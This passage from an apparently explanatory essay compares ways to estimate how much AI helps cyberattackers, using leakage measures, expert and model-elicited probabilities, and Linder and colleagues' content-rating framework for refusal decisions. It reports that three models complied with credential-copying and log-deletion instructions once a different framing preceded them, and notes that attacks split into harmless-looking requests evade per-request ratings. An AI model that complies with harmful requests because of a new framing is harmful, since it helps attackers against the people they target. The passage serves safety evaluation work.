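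Murray and colleagues define "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. This is multiplicative g-leakage, before taking the logarithm, for an attacker who gains 1 from success and 0 otherwise. They also divide the logarithm of the total increase in harm among the four factors. If AI doubles the number of attempts and multiplies the probability of success by 1.5, harm triples, an increase of 1.58 bits. One bit comes from the extra attempts and 0.58 bits from the higher chance of success, which is the only part that a measure of leakage for a single attacker would include.

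In two of the nine scenarios, late-2025 AI did not improve the estimated probability of success. Some of the estimates fell below their baselines. The researchers suggest that AI tools may slow down or mislead skilled attackers, and that their own estimation method explains part of the fall. But average leakage is never negative for an attacker who knows how reliable a tool is and can ignore it. An estimate below its baseline therefore means either that attackers trust the tool too much or that the estimate is wrong.

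Under the framework, modellers would also have to state what each attacker already knows, and would preferably report the difference alongside the ratio. But experts would have to assign probabilities to the options at every step, with and without the model, which would add to an already heavy workload. For one scenario, nine experts were each asked for up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, a language model played the experts. Where the two could be compared, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

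Leakage measures what an adversary learns, so it can miss the help a model gives by carrying out an attack itself. The model can raise the chance of success from near zero to near one without telling its user anything about how the attack works. Describing the attacker's beliefs in more detail would not fix this, so for these attacks an evaluator has to compare success rates directly.

### Scoring what a response contributes

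Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, address a more immediate decision, which is whether a model should answer a particular request. They found that three leading models refused a request to copy credentials and delete logs, then complied when a different introduction preceded the same instructions. Their framework therefore ignores the stated purpose and asks experts to rate the technical content on five scales:

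- how much of an attack the response would perform
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the response demonstrates
- how much the response would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests.

Linder and colleagues describe the offensive value of a response by how much it raises the likelihood that an attacker completes an action and how harmful that action would be. The product of the two is the increase in expected damage. But the framework doesn't measure the increase in likelihood directly. Instead, it combines the share of the attack that the response performs with the expertise the attacker would otherwise have needed.

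The share of the work a response completes can be a poor guide to how much it raises the chance of success. In the earlier task with nine easier steps and one hard one, completing all the easier steps raises the chance from 1.9% to only 5%, while completing just the hard step raises it to 38.7%. Linder and colleagues count the remaining workload, not just the number of steps, which solves the problem if the hard step is also the most laborious, but not if it is quick and depends on one obscure fact.

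A leakage calculation would show this difference and also distinguish between readers. The expertise rating is based on the assumption that an advanced response helps more people, but a response that gives a specialist the one detail they lack may be useless to a novice who can't follow it. However, someone would have to specify a prior and a gain function for every request, which nobody can do by hand for a service that answers millions of them. A developer could instead calculate the leakage for a sample of requests and check whether the ratings put them in the same order.

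Ratings also improve on leakage by including the benefit to defenders. A request to scan code for vulnerabilities might have the same additive leakage as a request to steal passwords, yet a developer has good reason to allow the first and refuse the second. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating one request at a time can miss an attack divided into harmless-looking parts, and recommend additional controls that consider requests together.
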